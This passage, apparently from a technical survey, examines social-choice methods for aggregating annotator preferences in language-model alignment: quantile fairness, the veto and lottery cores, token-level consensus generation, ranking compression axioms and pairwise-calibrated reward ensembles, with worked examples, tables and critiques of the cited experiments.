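which falls towards $1/e$ as $\ell$ grows. No higher value is possible if there are $\ell$ people who each object to a different response and are indifferent among the rest. Some response must have a probability of at least $1/\ell$, and the person who objects to it likes the policy no better than that bound allows. (Alamdari and colleagues' own example gives each person a different favourite instead. By their definition, an even policy then reaches a rank of about 63 per cent for everyone when $\ell$ is large, so the rewards have to be reversed to show that the bound is tight.)

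Since the centroid may be a poor policy, their algorithm looks for the highest $q$ achievable in the given case. For each candidate value, it calculates the return each person would need and uses linear programming to check whether any policy gives everyone at least that much.

However, quantile fairness is not proportional. In the 60/40 case, the policy has a rank of $p$ for the majority and $1-p$ for the minority, so $p = 0.5$ maximizes the lower of the two ranks. The answer would be the same if the minority made up 1 per cent of annotators.

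### Monitoring warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses can be normal, at risk or in the middle of an incident, and an inspector can visit at most one at a time. Each person cares about some of the warehouses and loses reward when incidents happen there. Loss sizes vary randomly between people. The researchers sampled 500,000 random policies for each problem to estimate ranks.

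The results are averages over ten random versions of the problem. Before the policies were scored, each person's return was rescaled to run from 0 for that person's worst policy to 1 for the best. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns. An approval rule picks the policy that the most people place above a given rank, here 80 or 90 per cent, and the Borda rule picks the one with the highest average rank.

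| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

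When five people each cared about a different warehouse, maximising the total return almost ignored one person. Quantile fairness gave the most equal results in both settings. With ten people, the Borda rule had slightly higher Nash welfare, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The comparison favours the rules based on ranks because the first two rules in the table used raw returns, whose scales were random, while the scores use rescaled returns. Adding up rescaled returns or maximising Nash welfare directly would have been a stronger competitor. The experiment did not test the veto core, so it supports using ranks more than it supports proportional vetoes.

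### What volume counts

Volume is a questionable way to count policies because it depends on how many responses are on the list. Suppose that in the 60/40 case someone adds exact copies of one response, or nonsense responses that every annotator values at zero. The table shows the total probability of the majority's answer under each approach, ignoring the small tolerance.

| Responses on the list | Continuous veto core | Nash welfare |
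|---|---|---|
| One answer for each side | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two copies of the majority's answer | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Two copies of the minority's answer | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Ten copies of the minority's answer | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| One answer for each side and 1,000 nonsense responses | anything from 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.60 |

The last row is the most serious problem for language models. When nearly every possible response is nonsense, policies that mostly produce nonsense make up nearly all the volume. Both sides can then use up their vetoes on those policies, and the core no longer helps decide between the policies each side prefers.

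Nash welfare avoids this problem because it doesn't involve counting policies, but it requires utilities with a zero point. The veto core doesn't require utilities, but it does require a measure that gives a weight to each set of policies. In their 2024 paper, Chaudhury and colleagues remark that any finite measure could replace volume. A developer might define one over viewpoints instead of texts, or base it on what a language model tends to write, as Chooi and colleagues do for single statements. Either choice would deal with the nonsense, but it would also determine how strong each group's veto is.

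### Consensus statements built token by token

Alamdari and colleagues say that their methods need further advances to scale beyond thousands of people, states and actions. Text generation is a far larger problem, since every unfinished sentence is a state and every possible next token is an action. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the lottery core to text generation. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would generate it.

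Their method lists all the complete statements under consideration and finds the lottery over them that maximises Nash welfare, which is a convex problem. It then turns this lottery, $p^*$, into a rule for choosing tokens. After a prefix $s$, the probability of the next token $a$ is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{p^*(\text{statements that begin with } s \text{ and then } a)}{p^*(\text{statements that begin with } s)}.$$

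Multiplying these fractions across a statement's tokens cancels everything except the statement's probability. Choosing tokens by this rule therefore reproduces the lottery exactly, and the lottery is in the core.

Blair and Larson checked this on a small artificial tree with three tokens to choose from at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. For each policy, they calculated the largest factor by which some group could improve every member's utility using only its own share of the probability. The factor stayed at 1 for the Nash policy however polarised the simulated people were. It grew with polarisation for a policy that chose statements uniformly and for one that always chose the statement with the highest total utility.

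Real statements are much longer. With only two options per token, a statement of 50 tokens has about $10^{15}$ possible versions. Choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time shortens the list of versions, but the core then protects groups only against statements still on the list. Blair and Larson prove that the resulting loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the blocks may leave out the statements that everyone values.

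The utilities are also a weakness, because a statement's probability shrinks with every extra token. A short statement can therefore have a utility thousands of times higher than a longer one that expresses the person's view better. Blair and Larson tested whether a length-adjusted version of this utility predicted the ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model received more of a person's written opinion, but they describe it as somewhat low even with the full text.

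When only a single statement is needed, they drop the core and search for the statement that does best for the least satisfied person. They compare methods on three questions from the Habermas machine data, scoring each statement by its perplexity under the model of the person it suits worst (lower is better).

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements | 2.87 |
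| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas machine procedure with the same language model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas machine statement | 15.69 |

Beam search optimizes for the same quantity that the table reports, so its lead is expected. People did not judge the statements in this comparison.

### Learning each party's reward

Blair and Larson take each person's utilities from a prompted model. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead learn them from comparisons, as ordinary RLHF does, but assume that each comparison is labelled with the party (a person or a group) that made it. They learn a linear reward for each party and then look for one policy with high Nash welfare. To guard against errors in the learned rewards, they judge each policy by the least favourable rewards that still fit the data.

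The parties share statistical strength. Suppose there are $M$ parties with $n$ comparisons each, every response has $d$ features, and the parties' tastes differ in only $r$ underlying directions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in each party's reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

The term with $d$, usually the largest number, is divided by $M$ because all the parties help to find the shared directions. The policy's Nash welfare is below the best possible by an amount of the same order, multiplied by a factor that grows when the comparisons contain little information about the responses the best policy would choose.

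This still does not put the policy in the core, because the guarantee compares it only with deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. When two parties want opposite answers to a prompt, a deterministic policy must disappoint one of them completely on that prompt. It can divide prompts between the parties, since Nash welfare here depends on each party's average reward over all prompts. The method also weights every party equally, so groups with 60 and 40 per cent of the annotators would count the same unless each annotator was a separate party.

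The zero point is also a problem here. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep the values positive, and they acknowledge that the choice of constant can change the best policy. Suppose one response gives two parties rewards of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 1. With a constant of 0.5, the products are 1.75 and 2.25, so the second response wins. With a constant of 2, they are 10 and 9, so the first wins. As the constant grows, maximising Nash welfare approaches maximising the sum of the rewards, and the protection for the party that does worse disappears.

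### A core for influence instead of utility

All these methods judge a policy by how well people do under it. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that this ignores whether people had an equal say. They study a group that repeatedly chooses one of several options, where everyone receives some reward from each choice. A person's decision share is the probability that the policy chooses their favourite option, or any of their favourites if several tie. The procedural core is defined like the lottery core, but with decision shares in place of utilities. The same derivative argument shows that a policy that maximises the product of decision shares is in the procedural core.

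A policy that maximises ordinary Nash welfare may not be in the procedural core. Suppose one person values two options at 1 and 0.99, and another values them at 0 and 1. Nash welfare is highest if the policy always picks the second option. The first person then gets a utility of 0.99 but has a decision share of zero, because the policy never picks their favourite. Alone, they could claim half the probability for their favourite, so they block the policy, and it is not in the procedural core.

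Caiata and colleagues prove that in any procedural-core policy, every group's favourites must together have a probability of at least that group's share of the population. If everyone has a single favourite, this leaves only random dictatorship, because the shares add up to 1. The procedural core therefore offers a choice of policies only when some people have tied favourites. The problem with compromises also returns for the four annotators who share x as their second choice. The procedural core never allows x, and all four would use x to block any policy it does allow, so no policy is in both cores.

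Caiata and colleagues accept this drawback. They cite psychological research on how much people value a fair process. In one example, a woman left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her case. The analogy with annotators seems weak. The woman wanted to be heard, and a method that counts an annotator's second choice arguably considers more of what they said than one that ignores it.

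They also measured how much utility is lost when people have equal influence, first in 7,776 artificial cases with two to ten people and then with 50 people's rankings of four options. The best possible score in each column is 1. The influence score is the part of the probability that can be traced in equal shares to people's favourites, and the utility score is total utility as a fraction of its maximum.

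| Policy | Influence, artificial | Utility, artificial | Influence, rankings | Utility, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Highest total utility | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Equal influence reduced total utility by only 3 per cent on average in the artificial cases, but random preferences rarely contain a compromise as good as x, and in the case with x the loss is 72 per cent. The rankings are also an odd test, because they come from an online experiment in which people ordered pictures by the number of dots in them, so the disagreements were counting mistakes, not differences in values.

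## Replacing many rankings with a few

A lottery divides the probabilities of one policy among groups. Developers could instead train several reward functions and give each group its share of them. Training one reward function per annotator would represent everyone but cost far too much, so developers have to replace the annotators' rankings with a smaller number. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study this step on its own. They start with $n$ annotators' rankings of $m$ responses and produce $k$ rankings, each standing for one reward function. The $k$ rankings count equally, may repeat, and need not match any annotator's ranking.

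### Three ways to represent annotators

A seat is now a whole ranking, and the quota is $n/k$ annotators. Halpern and colleagues define three axioms, which apply for every $t$ from 1 to $k$:

- Positional proportionality: if at least $t\cdot n/k$ annotators have a response in their top $\ell$, at least $t$ output rankings also have it in their top $\ell$. This must hold for every $\ell$.
- Pairwise proportionality: if at least $t\cdot n/k$ annotators rank one response above another, at least $t$ output rankings do so too.
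- Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC): if at least $t\cdot n/k$ annotators put the same set of responses on top, in any order, at least $t$ output rankings put that set on top.

None of these implies another. Suppose four annotators rank three responses and $k=2$, so the quota is two. Two annotators rank them xyz (x first, z last), one ranks them yzx, and one ranks them zxy. The table shows four possible outputs.

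| Output rankings | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| xzy, zyx | Yes | No, y is never above z | No, x and y are never the top two |
| yxz, zxy | No, x is never first | Yes | No, x is never first |
| xyz, yxz | No, z is always last | No, z is never above x | Yes |
| xyz, zxy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The 200 annotators with one, two and three reward functions

With $k=1$, the quota is the whole population, so only unanimous views count. Copying any one annotator's ranking satisfies all three axioms, because a unanimous view is also that annotator's view. In the 200-annotator example, even CBA would pass. (The paper also remarks that any ranking at all will do unless the annotators all agree, but ACB would fail here, since all 200 have B in their top two.)

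The standard fit can still fail this easy test. Suppose three annotators rank four responses as abxc, bcxa and caxb. All three place x in their top three, but a, b and c get 5 Borda points each and x gets only 3, so the fitted reward puts x fourth.

With $k=2$, the quota is 100, and outputting ABC twice satisfies all three axioms, even though the 70 annotators who rank A last get no ranking that does the same. With $k=3$, the quota falls to 66.7, so this group is large enough to have a claim. The table shows the checks for two outputs. It omits claims with only 35 supporters because they fall below the quota.

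| Axiom | Claim | Annotators | Rankings required | In ABC, ABC, BCA | In ABC, BCA, CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | A first | 130 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Positional | B in the top two | 200 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Positional | C in the top two | 70 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairwise | A above B, A above C | 130 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise | B above A, C above A | 70 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairwise | B above C | 165 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
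| PSC | A on top, A and B on top | 130 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PSC | B and C on top | 70 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both outputs pass. In each of them, the 70 get at least one reward function that ranks A last.

The second output is harder to defend, because it gives 65 per cent of annotators only one of the three reward functions. Their 130 votes equal 1.95 quotas, which the axioms round down to one. If the three reward functions voted on an answer, B would beat A by two to one, although 65 per cent of annotators prefer A. A larger $k$ makes the rounding less severe. With $k=20$, the 130 annotators are entitled to exactly 13 rankings and the other 70 to seven.

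Another remedy is to limit over-representation too. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related problem, choosing a few benchmarks to represent a large collection of language-model tests. Each benchmark ranks the models, much as an annotator ranks responses. For every model and every cut-off, the share of chosen benchmarks that place the model above the cut-off must be within $\varepsilon$ of the share in the full collection. (The paper also calls this positional proportionality, and uses "positional representation" for a minimum like the one above.) For the 200 annotators, the largest gap between the two shares is 17.5 percentage points if the chosen rankings are ABC, ABC, BCA and about 32 if they are ABC, BCA, CBA.

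### Filling a table and routing a flow

Halpern and colleagues prove that some output always satisfies positional proportionality, and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The algorithm fills a table with one column for each output ranking and one row for each place. If $r_{c,\ell}$ annotators have response $c$ in their top $\ell$, then $c$ must appear at least

$$t_{c,\ell} = \Big\lfloor \frac{k\, r_{c,\ell}}{n} \Big\rfloor$$

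times in the first $\ell$ rows. The algorithm starts at the top left and works along each row. It enters each response as often as the claims to first place require, then adds what the claims to the top two require, and so on. The top $\ell$ places of $n$ rankings hold $\ell n$ entries, so the numbers $t_{c,\ell}$ add up to at most $\ell k$, which is exactly the number of cells in the first $\ell$ rows. There is always enough room.

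A column may now contain the same response twice. With the four annotators above, the rows could be x z, then y x, then y z, so the left column has two y's and the right column has two z's. Swapping the entries in the last row fixes this, and the columns become xyz and zxy. Swapping within a row doesn't affect whether the axiom holds, because the axiom depends only on which row a response is in.

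Hall's marriage theorem shows that such swaps are always enough. Every response fills $k$ cells of the table, so any $s$ responses fill $ks$ cells. A row has only $k$ cells, so these responses must appear in at least $s$ rows. The theorem therefore lets us pick one entry from each row so that every response is picked exactly once. These entries become the first column, and the same argument works for the rest of the table.

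PSC can always be met too, but by a different proof, which represents each ranking as a path that starts from the empty set and adds one response at a time. For example, the ranking abcd passes through {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. PSC requires a certain number of output paths to pass through certain sets.

Choosing the rankings one at a time can leave some claims unmet. Suppose $k=3$ and six annotators rank four responses abdc, abcd, dcab, cdab, cbad and dbac. The quota is two, and eight sets have exactly two supporters each: {a}, {c}, {d}, {a, b}, {c, d}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}. If abdc and cdab are chosen first, each meets a new claim at every step, but {d} and {a, b, c} remain. No single ranking can meet both, because it would have to put d first and also keep it out of the top three. The rankings abcd, cdab and dbac meet all eight claims.

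To avoid such dead ends, the proof treats all the paths together as a flow. It sends $k/n$ of a unit along each annotator's path, for a total of $k$ units. If $n_S$ annotators put the set $S$ on top, then at least $n_S\cdot k/n$ units pass through $S$, which is at least the number of paths that PSC requires. By a standard theorem, if a fractional flow meets whole-number minimums, then so does some whole-number flow of the same size. This whole-number flow splits into $k$ paths, which are the output rankings. The algorithm only needs the sets on the annotators' own paths, at most $n(m+1)$ of them, so it also runs in polynomial time.

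### How pairwise proportionality fails

Halpern and colleagues prove that pairwise proportionality cannot always be satisfied. For every $k\ge 2$ and $n\ge k+2$, there are $n$ input rankings for which no $k$ output rankings satisfy it.

Their smallest case has four annotators, two output rankings and 24 responses, arranged in four loops of six. Within each loop, all four annotators prefer response 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 1, so both outputs must do the same. Only two annotators prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 3 to 4, and two prefer 5 to 6. Each of these three preferences must appear in at least one output.

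The six preferences in a loop form a cycle, so no ranking can follow them all. If one output followed none of the three split preferences in some loop, the other would have to follow all three as well as the unanimous ones, which is impossible. Each output must therefore follow at least one split preference in every loop.

Further unanimous preferences make this impossible. All four annotators prefer every even-numbered response in a loop to every odd-numbered response in the next loop, with the first loop following the fourth. A split preference always puts an odd-numbered response above an even-numbered one. A ranking that followed these unanimous preferences and a split preference in every loop would therefore put an odd-numbered response in the first loop above an even-numbered one, that response above an odd-numbered one in the second loop, and so on through all four loops, until it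 ranked a response above itself.

The four annotators' own rankings are consistent because each annotator follows none of the split preferences in one loop, a different loop for each annotator, and breaks just one in each of the other three. Each loop therefore has three annotators who each break a different one of its split preferences, which leaves every split preference with two supporters. Two output rankings are too few to divide the loops this way.

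For other values of $n$ and $k$, the proof counts loops. For example, a population of 200 could consist of five equal groups who rank 30 responses in five loops. By the same reasoning, each output ranking can follow split preferences in at most three loops, so three outputs can do so at most nine times in total. At least one of the five loops therefore has at most one output that follows any of its split preferences, and one output cannot follow them all.

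The limits on $n$ and $k$ are exact. With only $k+1$ annotators, a group that fills $t$ quotas has at least $t+1$ people, so a developer can leave out any one annotator and copy the rankings of the other $k$.

It is unclear how often the problem would occur with real annotators. An exhaustive search with four annotators and two outputs found no failure with up to seven responses. OpenAI's labellers ranked only four to nine responses at a time. Halpern and colleagues think a suitable output probably exists when the numbers are small, but leave open whether one usually exists for randomly drawn rankings.

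One weaker version requires twice as many supporters for a claim to $t$ rankings. The output can always satisfy it by using any ranking for half the seats and its reverse for the other half. This version is too weak to be useful, because the output can ignore the annotators' views and half the reward functions can reverse a preference that everyone shares. A better relaxation would let each claim fall short by at most one ranking, but nobody knows whether that is always possible.

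### When preferences fit on a line

The conflict disappears if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the responses can be arranged on a line so that each annotator likes responses less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of tax rates, where it would be surprising if a politician's first choice were 20 per cent, their second 70 per cent and their third 40 per cent. The 200 annotators' preferences are single-peaked on the line A, B, C.

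In this case, Halpern and colleagues prove that some output satisfies all three axioms, with every output ranking single-peaked on the same line. Their algorithm numbers the output rankings from 1 to $k$. If $t$ of them must place a response above one further right, it assigns that requirement to the first $t$ rankings. If the response must be above one further left, it assigns the requirement to the last $t$. It builds each ranking from the bottom, always placing a response from one end of the remaining line. It would get stuck only if each end had to stay above some other remaining response. This can't happen, because annotators who prefer one end to some other remaining response also prefer it to the opposite end, so the two ends would have separate groups of supporters that together outnumber the population.

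The second favourable case is single-crossing preferences, where the annotators can be lined up so that, for any two responses, a single point in the line separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The developer can then copy the rankings of $k$ evenly spaced annotators. Any group of consecutive annotators large enough to fill $t$ quotas contains at least $t$ of those chosen, so the copied rankings satisfy both pairwise proportionality and PSC.

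The 200 annotators also fit this pattern if they are ordered with the 130 who rank A first at one end, then the 35 who rank B first, then the 35 who rank C first. With $k=3$, the method copies the 67th, 134th and 200th annotators, which gives ABC, BCA and CBA. Counting from the other end gives BCA, ABC and ABC. The single-peaked algorithm also depends on direction. Reading the line of responses from A to C gives the first of these outputs, and reading it from C to A gives the second. The majority therefore gets one reward function or two depending on an arbitrary choice of direction.

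Real disagreements may not fit on a line. Elkind and colleagues point out that when rankings are single-peaked, only the two ends of the line can be anyone's last choice, so a single annotator who ranked B last would break the pattern in the example. Some annotators probably would rank B last, because responses differ in length and tone as well as in the side they take.

### Copying annotators' own rankings

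Using only copied rankings can rule out all three axioms, although a developer might prefer to do so because each reward function would then express a view that someone holds. Suppose $k=2$ and four annotators rank six responses abcdef, abdcfe, bacdfe and badcef. Everyone puts a and b on top, then c and d, then e and f, but the order within each pair varies. Any two annotators order exactly one pair the same way, and the other two annotators order that pair the opposite way. If a developer copies two of the rankings, neither copy contains the view that only the other two annotators share, although those two fill a quota. Combining abcdef with a new ranking, badcfe, satisfies all three axioms.

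Copying can fail even when the rankings are single-peaked along a line of responses, as these four are. If preferences are single-crossing, copying can satisfy pairwise proportionality and PSC, but Halpern and colleagues give an example with 14 responses in which it still fails positional proportionality.

Copying more rankings also helps. Procaccia and colleagues, who require benchmarks to come from the existing collection, prove that about $k\log m$ copied rankings can always match the positional guarantee possible with $k$ new ones. In the worst case, nearly that many are necessary. With $m = 1{,}000$ responses, $\log m$ is about 7, so copying could require several times as many reward functions as creating new ones.

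### The axiom that comparisons reveal

Pairwise proportionality is the axiom that ordinary comparison data reveal directly. The number of output rankings that must put $y$ above $z$ is

$$\big\lfloor k\,P(y \succ z) \big\rfloor,$$

so a developer can list every requirement from pooled comparisons, without complete rankings or annotators' names. Yet this is the axiom that sometimes cannot be met. Positional proportionality and PSC can always be met, but pairwise shares do not determine what they require.

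The two populations that split evenly on every pair, one divided between the rankings ABC and CBA and the other between BAC and CAB, show how the axioms differ when $k=2$. In both, any ranking together with its reverse satisfies pairwise proportionality, but positional proportionality and PSC each require the output to consist of the population's own two rankings. Because the pairwise shares are the same in both populations, a method that uses only those shares cannot recover first choices and must violate both of the stricter axioms for at least one population. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* and look for a set of reward functions that approximately matches the pairwise shares.

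Asking annotators for their favourite response would supply part of the missing information. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that records which of a few responses each annotator prefers. It has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, and at least ten people judged the same responses for over 2,500 prompts. First choices are enough to work out who has a claim to first place. In the 200-annotator example, they would show 130 votes for A and 35 each for B and C. But they would not show that the other 70 annotators all rank A last, which gives them a claim to a reward function of their own when $k=3$.

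### From rankings to reward functions

Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks every response on a fixed, finite list. They acknowledge that annotators sometimes give only scattered comparisons, but they leave open what guarantees are possible with partial rankings.

Because the list of responses is fixed, compression can also preserve only the disagreements that those responses bring out. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts, sampling four responses to each. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets contained a response that expressed traditional rather than secular values. When they asked a model to write four responses at once with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent.

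The theorems also do not cover new prompts. A reward function has to score responses that no annotator has seen, which Ge and colleagues describe as a much larger departure from classical voting than using scores instead of rankings. Even for prompts in the data, a developer who compresses the rankings for each prompt separately has to decide which ones belong to the same reward function. Three rankings for each of two prompts can be paired in six ways, and the axioms do not favour any of them. Some pairings might keep a group's views together, while others would combine one group's ranking on religion with another's on taxes.

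The reward model may also be unable to produce the rankings that the axioms require. For example, a linear reward with a single feature may be limited to ABC and CBA. Those two rankings are enough for the 200 annotators, since ABC, ABC and CBA also satisfy all three axioms when $k=3$. But if half the annotators ranked the responses BAC and half CAB, PSC with $k=2$ would require those two rankings, neither of which the model could produce. Halpern and colleagues suggest restricting the output to rankings that a learnable reward function can produce, but their only result of this kind is for single-peaked preferences.

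## Learning a reward ensemble from disagreement

Ranking compression starts from complete rankings, which developers rarely have. Pairwise calibration, which Halpern and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from the pairwise shares that ordinary comparison data can supply. It uses an ensemble of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $a_1,\dots,a_k$ that sum to one. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that prefer one to the other should match the share of annotators who do. The ensemble's share is

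$$\hat P(y \succ z) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,z)\big],$$

and the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat P(y\succ z) - P(y\succ z)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the base model. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Each reward function gives its full weight to the response it scores higher, however small the gap.

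In the 200-annotator example, an ensemble is exactly calibrated if its rewards rank the responses ABC, BCA and CBA, with weights 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. A single reward that ranks them ABC misses the three shares by 35, 35 and 17.5 percentage points, for an average squared error of 0.092.

### How many rewards it takes

An exactly calibrated ensemble always exists, because developers could in principle give every annotator's own reward function equal weight. For one prompt with $m$ responses, $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ reward functions are enough. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every share exactly.

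Not every table of shares can come from a population. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three shares can sum to at most 200 per cent, which rules out 70 per cent on each. With many responses there are far more conditions like this one. An algorithm that always found exact ensembles could also determine which tables are possible, and could therefore be used to solve minimum feedback arc set, an NP-hard problem of ordering items to contradict as few given preferences as possible.

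Approximate calibration needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ rewards. To prove it, let $k$ be $1/(4\varepsilon)$, rounded up. Draw $k$ annotators at random, with replacement, and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On a pair where a share $P$ of annotators prefers $y$, the ensemble's share has mean $P$ and variance

$$\frac{P(1-P)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k} \le \varepsilon.$$

This variance is the expected squared error on that pair. The bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over pairs, and at least one draw must do as well as the average draw. An ensemble of 25 rewards is therefore enough for an error of 0.01, whatever the number of annotators, prompts or responses. The proof shows only that such an ensemble exists. Developers can't draw it this way because they never see the annotators' reward functions.

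It can be impossible to meet every exact pairwise floor at once, but an average tolerates errors on some pairs. In the smallest counterexample that Halpern and colleagues give for ranking compression, suppose a developer copies two of the four annotators. If the four split three to one on a pair, the squared error is 0.0625 whichever two are copied. If they split evenly, the error is 0.25 for two of the six possible choices of annotators and zero for the other four, which averages to 1/12 over the six choices. So at least one choice has an average error across pairs of at most 1/12 (about 0.083), even though every choice breaks some floor.

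Calibration also carries over from a finite dataset to new pairs. If $n$ annotators judge each pair, noise in the recorded shares raises the measured error by the average of $P(1-P)/n$. This amount is the same for every ensemble, so minimising the measured error is still the right aim. The number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$ and to the flexibility of the reward model, but the constants are very large. For eight linear rewards on 4,096 features, the bound on the gap between measured and expected error falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only at about 39 million pairs. The datasets in the experiments have between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs.

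### Training each reward on what the others miss

Halpern and colleagues train their ensembles one reward at a time. The first reward fits the recorded shares. Each later reward fits the residual, the part of the shares that the ensemble so far does not explain:

$$\min_{r_j}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(y\succ z) - \hat P_{j-1}(y\succ z) - \sigma(r_j(x,y)-r_j(x,z))\big)^2\Big].$$

After adding each reward, they refit all the weights to minimise the error on the training data. They stop after a fixed number of rewards or when the error on separate validation data stops falling. The method is a heuristic, with no proof that it finds a good ensemble.

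It works well on the 200-annotator example if each pair appears equally often in both orders and rewards can score responses freely.

| Rewards | Weights | A over B | A over C | B over C | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.092 |
| ABC, CBA | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.007 |
| ABC, CBA, BCA | 0.65, 0.175, 0.175 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0 |

The first reward overstates the support for A over B and C, and for B over C, so the second reverses all three preferences. The third corrects the remaining error on B and C. These rewards match the three groups of annotators exactly, but partly by luck, because the other set of 200 annotators has the same pairwise shares and so leads to the same three rewards. Nobody in that set ranks the responses CBA, and 70 annotators in it hold rankings, BAC and CAB, that match none of the rewards.

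### Four datasets and a weak benchmark

Halpern and colleagues trained eight rewards on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. They compared ensembles of these rewards with the best possible single deterministic reward, which sides with the majority on every pair. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than the single reward on all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six rewards.

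The benchmark is easy to beat when annotators are closely divided. Let $p$ be the majority's share on a pair. The best single reward has a squared error of $(1-p)^2$. An ensemble made of any reward and its exact reverse, with equal weights, predicts an even split on every pair and has an error of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The difference is

$$(1-p)^2 - \big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2 = \tfrac34 - p,$$

so this uninformative ensemble beats the best single reward whenever the average majority is below 75 per cent.

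| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Advantage of always predicting an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% | −0.09 |

If the new prompts resemble the rest of each dataset, the results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are weak evidence that the ensembles learned anything about annotators. The result on Reddit summaries is the most convincing.

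A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward whose predicted probabilities are treated as shares. In the 200-annotator example, its average squared error is 0.011, much closer to the two-reward ensemble's 0.007 than to the deterministic reward's 0.092.

To test whether the rewards differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings clearly differed, though less so for the Reddit data. They also picked some prompts by hand and published the responses that five rewards ranked highest. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five top responses were cautious and neutral, and they differed mainly in tone and emphasis. The rewards in an ensemble can apparently rank responses differently without any of them reflecting a person's firm opinion.

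### Calibrated rewards need not represent anyone

In the emoji example, a fixed minority of four annotators in ten favours emojis on all ten prompts. A calibrated ensemble must put 40 per cent of its weight behind emojis on each prompt, but different rewards can supply that weight each time. With five rewards of equal weight, two must favour emojis on each prompt. If all five do so equally often, the ensemble is exactly calibrated, but each reward agrees with the minority on only four of the ten prompts.

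The same thing can happen within one prompt. Of the 200 annotators, 35 per cent rank A last. In any exactly calibrated ensemble, rewards that prefer C to A have a total weight of 0.35, and those that prefer C to B have a total weight of only 0.175. Rewards that rank B first, C second and A last must therefore have a total weight of at least 0.175, half the share of annotators who rank A last. Calibration guarantees this group no more than that, since the rankings of the other 200 annotators form an exactly calibrated ensemble in which rewards that rank A last have a total weight of only 0.175.

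Calibration therefore constrains only totals. It is close to proportionality when there are two responses to one prompt, but it guarantees much less to a group that agrees across many responses or prompts. The ensemble in the sampling proof would treat such groups better, because each of its rewards represents a real person's preferences. If eight rewards were drawn at random, a group of 35 per cent would have none of them only about 3 per cent of the time. But a developer can't draw such a sample without knowing each annotator's preferences.

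If some of the disagreement comes from the forced choices that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes, an ensemble could contain a reward function for a group of people who had no preference.

### Who counts as an outlier

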